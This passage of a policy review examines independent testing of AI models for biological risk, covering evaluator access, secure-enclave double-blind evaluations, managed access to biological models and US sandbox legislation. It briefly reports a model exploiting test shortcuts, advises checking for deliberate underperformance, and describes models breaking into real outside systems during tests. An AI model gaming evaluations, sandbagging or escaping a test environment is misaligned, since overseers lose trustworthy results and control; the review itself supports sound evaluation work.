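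- *Supplementation* adds expertise that the developer lacks, for instance when a biosecurity organisation writes test questions for it.

The distinction is useful because each purpose needs different access. Repeating a test requires the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a nearly identical model, while an evaluator with its own methods mainly needs time with the model. The Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold, which would be a sensible use of a short testing period.

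The Forum also wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Limiting access protects trade secrets and reduces the chance of a leak. But the developer judges what is necessary, and it may not know which information would reveal its mistakes. Anthropic did not think to list its contractors' platforms as a risk, so an evaluator given only the minimum information would not have heard of them.

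OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state which of three claims a test supports: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards resist attack. The claim determines the right *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and other software around the model. An evaluator comparing two models should use the same harness for both, or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. An evaluator measuring what one model can do at its best should use the strongest harness a capable user could reasonably build.

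OpenAI supports this with examples from other fields. In cybersecurity tests by the UK institute, a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the score as a lower bound. Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take people about 13 hours, but lowered the figure to about 6 after finding that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tests.

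Evaluators should also look for leaked answers, faulty questions, refusals and signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI advises them on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol the following month included Codex results. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions but kept control of its methods. This arrangement seems right, since a developer usually knows best how to make its model perform well.

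Most of this advice makes a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving. But it has little to do with independence. OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report includes the computing budget and the safeguards in place, but not the length of access, the source of funding or the developer's rights over publication. An evaluator with only two days' access to the model and no right to publish could still follow all of the advice. AEF-1 and OpenAI's guidance are most useful together.

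### How much can outsiders do on these terms?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times, which make confident conclusions difficult. SecureBio had at most eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough to run the question sets repeatedly and hold 22 hours of conversation but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

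Like weak elicitation, a short test mainly makes reassuring results less reliable, and developers need those results to justify a release. Even if nobody gets past the safeguards in a week, a patient attacker might do so in a month. Gradual releases help because an evaluator can keep testing while only trusted customers have access, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra over three weeks in November, which is an improvement but still too short for a large human trial.

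A more basic problem is that evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. People who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to the research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if no contract requires it. The GPT-5.5 report is some evidence that SecureBio resists this pressure, since the report includes criticisms that OpenAI's summary omitted. But the public sees only the assessments that go ahead, so it cannot know whether a company has ever turned away a harsher evaluator.

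In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to that of employees. This could give evaluators more time and information. Kalkar and colleagues point out that disagreements over publishing have already arisen, and they worry that evaluators who work on a company's terms will come to share its view of what needs testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes agreements that cover access, the handling of sensitive information, independence and legal protection. It also suggests rotating evaluators to keep them from growing too familiar with the company, and warns against giving the developer too much control over their notes. Rotation would be hard in biology because there are few evaluators.

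Independent testing also needs funding. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs on some projects and accepts no payment on others. Payment that does not depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to report favourable findings, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Evaluators that refuse payment rely on donors, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would make evaluators less dependent on individual developers, but an industry that controlled the fund could still favour lenient evaluators, so they would be truly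 independent only if someone other than the companies chose them.

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and more money would not quickly produce them, because the work requires knowledge of both AI testing and a field such as virology. The Frontier Model Forum calls that combination rare. A few organisations therefore fill several roles at once. If SecureBio's virology questions turned out to be a poor measure of laboratory skill, the developers' results and the outside check would be wrong in the same way. A second evaluator with its own tests would reduce that risk, but may be hard to find.

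## Secure enclaves: testing a private model with private questions

SecureBio relies on contracts to protect the test questions it sends to developers' servers. It could keep the questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the model's weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. An ordinary test therefore exposes either the questions or the weights.

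Both developers' models and evaluators' test questions have leaked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked benchmark data.

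Leaked test questions can do more damage in biology than in most subjects because, besides spoiling the test, a question about dangerous biology may contain information that could help an attacker. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that a developer who knows exactly how an evaluator measures something can improve the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose software detected official emissions tests and changed how the car ran. A developer that wanted a reassuring biology result could similarly train its model to fail the known questions while leaving most of the model's knowledge intact.

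Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the privacy problem. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> the information the evaluator requires. The problem arises if the two overlap (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). It is mutual if the evaluator's private information also overlaps with what the owner requires (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅).

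The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer seldom needs to read the questions. But the developer does want assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and usually gets this by watching the evaluator work, which reveals the questions. With a secure enclave, the developer can instead check what the test will do without seeing the questions.

### Two kinds of sandbox

People use the word "sandbox" for two different protections. One limits the effects of a model's actions. For example, a model learning to repair software might work on a computer with no internet connection, so that its mistakes cannot damage other systems. The other keeps information secret by letting two parties each put in something private and releasing only an agreed result.

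Keeping test questions secret does not automatically contain the model, or vice versa. A well-contained model on the developer's own servers may still expose every question to the developer. An enclave could hide the questions and still run software that lets the model use outside tools. A list of biology questions mainly needs secrecy, whereas an agentic task, in which the model runs programs and takes many steps, needs both secrecy and containment.

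### How the hardware protects both sides

A secure enclave is a computing space whose contents the hardware hides even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists three properties. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts the memory with keys the host's operating system never holds. Integrity means the hardware detects tampering with that memory. Attestation means it signs a record of the software loaded at launch, so someone elsewhere can check it before sending data.

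Trask and colleagues explain how the attestation works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a *hash* of the next layer before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes, and the user compares them with the expected ones. The report also includes a random number that the user supplied, which proves that the report is new.

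Unlike the third-party attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, this *hardware attestation* confirms only which software is running.

A fingerprint is of little use unless the user knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public and everyone who builds the program from it gets an identical copy. Then, if the enclave's operator ran different software, a single honest person could expose the mismatch by rebuilding the program and publishing its fingerprint.

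An enclave that protects one customer from a cloud company can also protect two customers from each other, but both have to approve the same program. The textbook case involves two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that accepts both balances, outputs only the name of the richer person and deletes everything else. They send in their balances only after confirming that an enclave is running the program. In an AI test, the secrets are a model and a set of questions, and the output is a score.

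The program may also be secret, since a developer's software for running its model can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list might include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but none that can send data out of the enclave.

### A test from start to finish

In the invented example of Wren, a model that might help amateurs copy a bakery's secret cake, the bakery hires an evaluator, who writes 80 questions based on the real recipe. The bakery does not want Wren's developer to read the questions, and the developer does not want the evaluator to copy Wren.

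1. **Mock data.** Each side shares a harmless stand-in. The evaluator provides three questions about an ordinary sponge, and the developer provides a dummy model that accepts questions and returns meaningless text.
2. **Evaluation code.** The evaluator uses the stand-ins to write a program that puts each question to the model, marks the answer and calculates the percentage correct.
3. **Approval by both sides.** The developer checks that the program cannot copy Wren. The evaluator checks that the developer's code cannot copy the questions. They also agree on who will receive the result.
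4. **Hardware attestation.** Each side independently checks the signed report to confirm that the enclave is running the approved software.
5. **Encrypted transfer.** The developer sends Wren and the evaluator sends the 80 questions, each through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. **Execution.** The program runs, and neither side can watch.
7. **Release of the agreed output.** The enclave sends out the score and nothing else.
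8. **Deletion.** The enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory, so nobody can read anything left there.

Either party can rent the enclave. The one that does so can switch it off but has no other special powers.

Choosing what to output in step 3 is harder for biology than for cakes. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often request a version of the model without refusals. If the developer supplies one and the enclave releases its full answers, a dishonest evaluator could ask for real help with a weapon and the developer would never find out. If the enclave releases only a score, no human expert can read the answers, so the program has to mark them automatically, which works well for multiple-choice questions but badly for open-ended ones.

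### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for this kind of collaboration, ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out together. Both sides used public material in place of their secrets. Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model, instead of one of its own, and the institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, instead of its confidential tests.

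The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the model and data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the time. People spent the rest preparing and approving the work. They found the technical detail difficult, and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon that browsers use to mark a secure connection.

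Those 28 minutes are probably close to a minimum, because the model and the questions were already public and so nobody had a commercial reason to object. Lawyers and security staff would presumably take much longer to approve a test of a company's best model on a government's confidential questions.

The secrecy was also incomplete. The evaluator could see GPT-2's architecture, and Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, though not its data. They nevertheless concluded that the basic research problems were solved and that companies could no longer use secrecy as a conclusive excuse for refusing access. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an early supporter of OpenMined's software. Bucknall and colleagues were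 more cautious because the trial had covered only a benchmark and had revealed the architecture.

### The first test with real secrets

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let two outside organisations separately test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive proprietary model, in an enclave. The organisations were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

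AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

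Trask and colleagues list biological hazards among the subjects of AVERI's prompts, along with chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. But AVERI was testing whether the model would produce harmful content, not whether it could troubleshoot an experiment or design a protein, so the test provides little evidence about biological capability. Trask and colleagues do not report the number of biological prompts or any scores, nor do they specify whether any of Singapore's prompts concerned biology.

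| | 2024 trial | August 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology data set | Unused AILuminate prompts; separately, Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Main hardware | AMD processor, one NVIDIA H100 | Intel processor, one NVIDIA H100 |
| Code | Both sides could read the evaluation code | Some of Google's code stayed hidden |
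| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services, among others |
| Published result | Time taken | That the method worked; no scores |

The pilot is still an important advance on the 2024 trial, because both sides had something to lose. But it fell short of the ideal procedure, because AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts. To allow that, Google would have had to rewrite much of its software to use only functions from an approved list, which the participants considered too much work for a pilot. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it.

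Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. They could compare its fingerprint with one Google published, but could not derive the fingerprint themselves from the source code.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses in its run. This suited a test of harmful content because people often have to judge such content. If the model were more capable and did not refuse, the same arrangement would give the evaluator potentially dangerous answers without the developer's knowledge. The evaluator would then need strict rules for its staff.

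The US government is also studying the method. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Its announcement lists trade secrets, data protection and national security as reasons for keeping models or tests confidential, but does not mention biology. The agreement does not commit any company to an enclave test.

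Governments may have the most to gain, because some of their biological scenarios draw on classified information. But they would have to trust the hardware with that information, which requires more confidence in its security than protecting a commercial benchmark does.

### What a double-blind score proves

A published score from AVERI would have been good evidence that Google had not trained the model on the questions. If a test followed the full procedure, readers could also be confident that the score came from the code both sides had approved. With these assurances, Singapore's institute, for example, could reuse its prompts on later models with less fear that they had leaked.

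An enclave cannot make a test valid. If a biology question has the wrong answer key, the program will mark it wrongly, and the chip will still sign the record of the software that did the marking. Secrecy can make such mistakes harder to find, since the developer cannot examine the questions its model supposedly got wrong. In response to the objection that evaluators' work should be open to scrutiny, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could assess evaluators and that less sensitive tests could be more open. For biology, a second specialist organisation could also review the questions before anyone loads them into the enclave.

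Secrecy does not help with elicitation either. An evaluator can change its prompts freely because they are private data, but a change to the approved code, such as a new tool for the model, needs fresh approval. If each approval took about 27 minutes, as in 2024, approving 20 separate changes would take about nine hours. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark that it could have helped an outside evaluator find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Developers could still offer general advice before a double-blind test, but they could not see where an attempt had gone wrong.

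The two pilots also used only fixed sets of prompts. This approach would suit OpenAI's ratings, which rely heavily on benchmarks, better than Anthropic's, which depend more on expert judgement. An enclave might eventually host long conversations or agentic tasks, but neither pilot included them.

Finally, the tested model may not be the one the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could have reason to swap versions, because the version that tests as safest may be less useful to customers. As a modest first step, they propose giving each version an arbitrary identification number. This would help evaluators tell whether two tests covered the same model, though they would still have to trust the developer to label each version correctly.

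*Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further and proposes running the test in an enclave and publishing the signed result in a public registry. The public service would also run in an enclave, so users could check that it was running the tested model. A prototype gave the expected benchmark results at 2.2 times the cost of using ordinary processors. The check would need to cover the filters as well as the model, since a change to either can alter how much help a user gets. It would also have to allow for harmless differences between the tested checkpoint and the released version.

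### Whom each side still has to trust

An enclave requires users to trust the companies that make and house the machines instead of the other party. According to Trask and colleagues, the user has to believe that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not work together against them. Users also have to trust the manufacturer for the lowest layers of the chip's software, which are secret. However, the manufacturer supplies the same layers to all its customers, which makes it harder to target one of them.

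In the August pilot, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud service and helped to verify the attestation, so AVERI relied partly on Google for protection against Google. There is no sign that Google abused this position, and the chips came from Intel and NVIDIA. But the 2024 trial was better in this respect, because Microsoft's cloud belonged to neither side. A developer that owns a cloud business could rent the enclave from a competitor.

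The location of the machine matters because enclaves protect less well against someone who can physically reach it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that designers have traded resistance to physical attack for speed, so users must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated the attestation on recent systems, and that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against.

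Enclaves can also leak information through *side channels*, indirect clues to a computation such as how long it takes or how much power it uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists side channels among the reasons enclaves on AI chips need more research before regulators can depend on them. It also warns that a chip's built-in cryptography cannot be updated, so fixing a serious weakness would mean replacing the hardware. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether any enclaves are affected.

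Side channels are more of a concern for larger models. In both pilots, the model fit on a single NVIDIA H100, which in the August pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model's design. Newer systems can encrypt the links between several chips in one machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Trask and colleagues leave tests across many machines for future work. Speed is a smaller obstacle, since they say that running in an enclave reduces computing performance by less than 5%.

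Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no special chips, but the developer must give up some control and both sides must agree on whom to trust. In a somewhat similar programme that NIST started in July 2026, volunteers submit AI models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. One of the first tasks involves genomics images, though it measures general research ability, not misuse. A small evaluator and a cautious developer may find it easier to trust an intermediary they both know than a chain of signatures that few people can check.

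### How much access to protect

An enclave is only one way to make outside testing safer, and it suits some kinds of access better than others. Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Their framework has three levels of access, which are separate from the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose for audits.

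| Level | What the evaluator gets | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documents | Basic checks and finding weaknesses |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal information, such as how likely the model considered each word, and often the ability to train it further | Getting better performance from the model |
| AL3, white-box | The weights, other internal data, training data and full documents | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

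Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access adds to particular security risks. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Changing them is the most dangerous, because someone could remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour. Even ordinary questions carry some risk, since a person who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

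They recommend enclaves to protect against model theft and accidental exposure. In principle, an enclave could also give evaluators the benefits of white-box access without giving them the weights. For example, an approved program could examine what happens inside a model as it answers a biology question and release only a summary. The August pilot did not attempt this, and gave AVERI little more than black-box access with better secrecy.

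The framework mainly protects the developer. Bucknall and colleagues complain that proposals for outside testing usually neglect the evaluator's privacy. In one of RUSI's recommendations, Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to log and review test sessions. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but if the developer can read the logs, it can read the evaluator's questions. The 2024 trial suggests a compromise, since it gave both sides a log of the actions taken in the project. Such a log could record who approved a program and when it ran, without recording the evaluator's questions.

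Other recommendations are less technical, such as vetting evaluators, making their passwords expire automatically and agreeing in advance on how to report a breach. These measures would help with any test, and many evaluators could adopt them long before they could run an enclave.

### When a closed environment is open

RUSI's framework concentrates on what people might do with access and largely sets aside misbehaviour by the model. A shared facility has to plan for both, as events later in 2026 showed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems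 during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. None of these were biology tests, but the same mistake could happen in any environment that gives a model tools. It may be more likely in a shared facility, where the developer, the evaluator and the host could each assume that another had checked the connections. One named party should be responsible for that check, and should try to reach an outside address from the closed environment before anyone loads a model.

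Hardware attestation could help if the signed record covered the network settings, because both sides could then confirm that the enclave blocked outside connections. It would not help if both had approved the wrong settings. Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model tried to alter its sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. But ordinary attestation records only the software loaded at launch. To catch a later change, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software while the model ran, and someone would have to decide in advance how to respond to a failed measurement.

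## Biological AI models and proposals for public test facilities

A secure enclave helps a developer that wants to keep its model secret. Many developers of *biological AI models*, which learn mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences, instead publish their models for anyone to download. Outsiders can test these models freely but may find little written about the models' risks. Many of the developers are university research groups, which describe a new model in a scientific paper, usually without a separate safety report.

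### What the papers disclose

A biological AI model typically produces a prediction, a score or a design rather than a conversation. For example, it might predict the shape of an enzyme used in washing powder. Most of the tests in a system card suit such a model badly, because it cannot answer questions about a failed experiment and may have no refusals to evaluate. Readers interested in safety want to know how well the model does on the few tasks that matter for misuse, but the paper describing it mostly reports accuracy to show that the model is useful to science.

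Carter and Butchello (2026) argue in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, that a full safety report for every model would waste a lot of effort because many models add little to biosecurity risk. It is harder to identify the models that add more. Large developers have assessed their own models, but in different ways, and there is no established method for assigning a risk level. Carter and Butchello suggest starting from a rubric that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025.

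The clearest safety measure in the papers on leading models is excluding some data from training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, summarise two cases. Excluding viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related benchmarks. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells), and the model then did poorly on some prediction tasks about viruses that infect people.

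The developers' measurement of the effect is useful because a list of excluded data does not show whether the exclusion made any difference. A lower score than that of a similar model trained on all the data is also better evidence than a low score alone, which could have other causes.

Developers also publish their terms of access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an *application programming interface* (API), which sends users' requests to a copy on the company's servers and returns the results. People with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model's weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and provides a smaller version openly for academic research.

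Carter and Butchello note that companies often consider misuse when they set such terms, but the terms also protect revenue. A university affiliation is much better evidence that a user is not a commercial competitor than that the user is harmless.

### Managed access

Carter and Butchello propose that developers give only verified users access to the riskier models. They sort models into four risk levels and, at each level, set a stricter test for downloading a model than for using it through an API.

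| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of many organisms' sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A design model for one virus used in gene therapy, unlikely to work for others | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
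| 4, high | A model trained on data about dangerous pathogens and validated in new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above the lowest level, the requirement is one step less strict for models offered through an API, because the host keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual patterns of use.

Suppose a doctoral student in plant science wants to use a level 3 model. To use the API, she would need little more than a university email address. To download it, she would also have to confirm her identity (perhaps on a video call), show a link to the scientific community (such as a publication), and give a reason for the download. For a level 4 download, she would also have to document her project, and the developer might check it with a colleague at her university.

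The developer chooses the risk level, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, and either the developer or the platform hosting the model decides who can use it. No regulator is involved. For developers without such experts, Carter and Butchello list factors that should raise the level, such as new experimental data or an ability to generalise across many organisms. But research groups gain citations from open release, so they have a reason to choose a low level.

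The framework would allow more scrutiny than most companies permit. Carter and Butchello count peer review and reproducing results as legitimate reasons for access, including access to the full code, data and weights where possible. A qualified critic of a level 4 model could therefore examine much more than outside readers of Anthropic's system cards saw. Everyone else might learn very little, because the framework does not require developers to publish the assessment behind the level they choose.

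A short public explanation of the level would let others dispute it. It would also create some attention hazard, because a "level 4" label would show people which models are most worth misusing. This added hazard seems small, since the application form for a restricted model already shows that the developer considers it sensitive.

The evidence for the framework is expert opinion. Carter and Butchello conducted six interviews about existing access schemes and another 15 about their own proposal, then held a workshop. This is a reasonable way to find out whether developers could accept the checks, but it cannot show how much misuse the checks would prevent.

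### Five levels for data

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues take that idea further and propose controlling the most sensitive data before it becomes generally available to AI developers. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a recent conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

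The five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what a model could learn from it. They are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; this is the vast majority of biological data and stays unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
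| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for epidemics in animals and for spread between species |
| BDL-3 | Traits that affect how dangerous a virus is to people |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known natural forms |

NTI's framework relies on developers' judgement, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to write the levels into regulations. Scientists and policymakers would turn the broad categories into precise definitions, and the organisations that hold the data would check who uses it. The rules would cover newly created data, and policymakers would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak so that health officials could share data quickly.

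For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend *trusted research environments*, where approved researchers send their code to the data and only results that pass a risk check can leave the environment. OpenSAFELY in England works this way with health records. Unlike an enclave, this arrangement requires users to trust the operator. Bloomfield and colleagues also discuss enclaves, but warn that nobody has found a way to durably hide sensitive data throughout a research project.

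Some trusted research environments keep a public log of every job that researchers run on real data. A similar log for biological AI could disclose that someone had trained a model on restricted data, and for what purpose, without revealing the data. The operator would keep the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data inside the environment. But existing examples come mainly from health research and do not involve large AI training runs.

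Bloomfield and colleagues base the levels on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a model learns dangerous abilities mainly from data about what viruses do, and less from sequences alone. They present the scheme as a set of hypotheses to test, and acknowledge that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, data at the lower levels would matter more than the scheme implies, and the levels would need revision.

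Congress took a more limited step on data in the defence act for 2026, which gives the Defense Department until 18 December 2026 to set rules for storing biological data from research that the department funds entirely. The rules must include tiered access controls, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245 ("Biological data for artificial intelligence")*. But their main purpose is to make the data easier to use for AI, so the department could comply without adopting anything like the BDLs.

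### The defence sandbox

A small university group that wanted to test its model for dangerous abilities would need computing power and biosecurity expertise, and a public facility could supply both. American legislators have proposed bills for two facilities that they call sandboxes, but these are designed for developing products or trying out policies, not for helping groups test their models.

*Policy Options for AIxBio*, a staff white paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), includes the idea of a defence sandbox. The commission advises Congress, and "AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biotechnology. The paper lists ideas under consideration, not formal recommendations. It suggests that the Defense Department partner with industry to develop near-term military uses of AI in biotechnology.

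The white paper also proposes two ideas more closely related to disclosure. An independent group overseen by NIST would assess the biological risks of AI models quickly enough not to delay innovation. Developers and scientific journals would help write guidance on when to publish the code of a model that could cause harm. Congress took up the sandbox proposal before these two.

In September 2024 Representative Ro Khanna, a member of the commission, introduced the *AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act* (H.R. 9626). It would have required the Defense Department to plan a secure computing environment for testing AI models trained on biological data, and for developing and testing the resulting products, such as medical countermeasures and new materials. Only projects with some defence funding and early signs of success could have taken part. "Testing" mainly meant finding out whether a model or product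 worked, and the bill did not mention misuse.

Congress Docket's *AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act* (2024) shows no action after the day Khanna introduced the bill, and AGORA's *H.R. 9626, DOD Secure Computing and Data Storage Plan Development* lists it as defunct. But the idea survived in another form in the 2025 defence bill. Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* explains that the House version included a similar plan, while the Senate version had a pilot programme. Congress enacted the Senate's pilot in December 2024 as section 236 of the act.

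The commission described the pilot as a public-private "sandbox", although section 236 does not use the word. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024) requires the Defense Department to partner with private organisations and lets it offer them laboratories and computing for a fee. The pilot had to start within a year and runs for five years. In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed another $5 million for an "AIxBio Sandbox", according to NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025).

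The defence act for 2026 also created a task force on AI sandboxes across the department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) describes the task force's purpose as helping staff experiment with AI, with no special role for biology.

A proposal for 2027, in the Senate committee's June 2026 bill, is closer to an evaluation programme. It would require the Defense Department to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar the department from buying non-compliant models, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). This could give developers a commercial reason to show their evidence to the government, though not to the public. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the annual defence bill on 8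 December, but the framework will bind the department only if the final law includes it.

### The governance sandbox at NIST

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Most of it concerns sellers of synthetic DNA, who would have to screen their orders and customers. Section 5 would also give NIST a year to set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox", where it would securely test tools for biosecurity, biosafety and responsible innovation. Outside experts would help NIST develop and test ways of governing biotechnology.

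Testing a policy before imposing it on everyone makes sense in this field. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) describes how the US government tightened its rules after the anthrax attacks of the early 2000s but rarely evaluated them. Some of those rules would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them. NIST could, for example, ask 20 laboratories to try NTI's user checks on a harmless model and record how many legitimate applicants the checks reject.

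| | AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act | Defence pilot (section 236) | NIST governance sandbox (S. 3741) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Lapsed | Law since December 2024 | Pending in November 2026 |
| Who may enter | Selected projects with defence funding, and partner laboratories | Members of partnerships with the Defense Department | Agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups that NIST considers appropriate |
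| What it tests | Models trained on biological data, and their products | Near-term uses of AI in biotechnology for national security | Biosecurity tools and methods of governance |
| Required reporting | A plan and a briefing for two congressional committees | Periodic reports to the defence committees, unclassified but with an optional classified annex | An annual report to the Secretary of Commerce |
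| Duty to publish evaluations | None | None | None |

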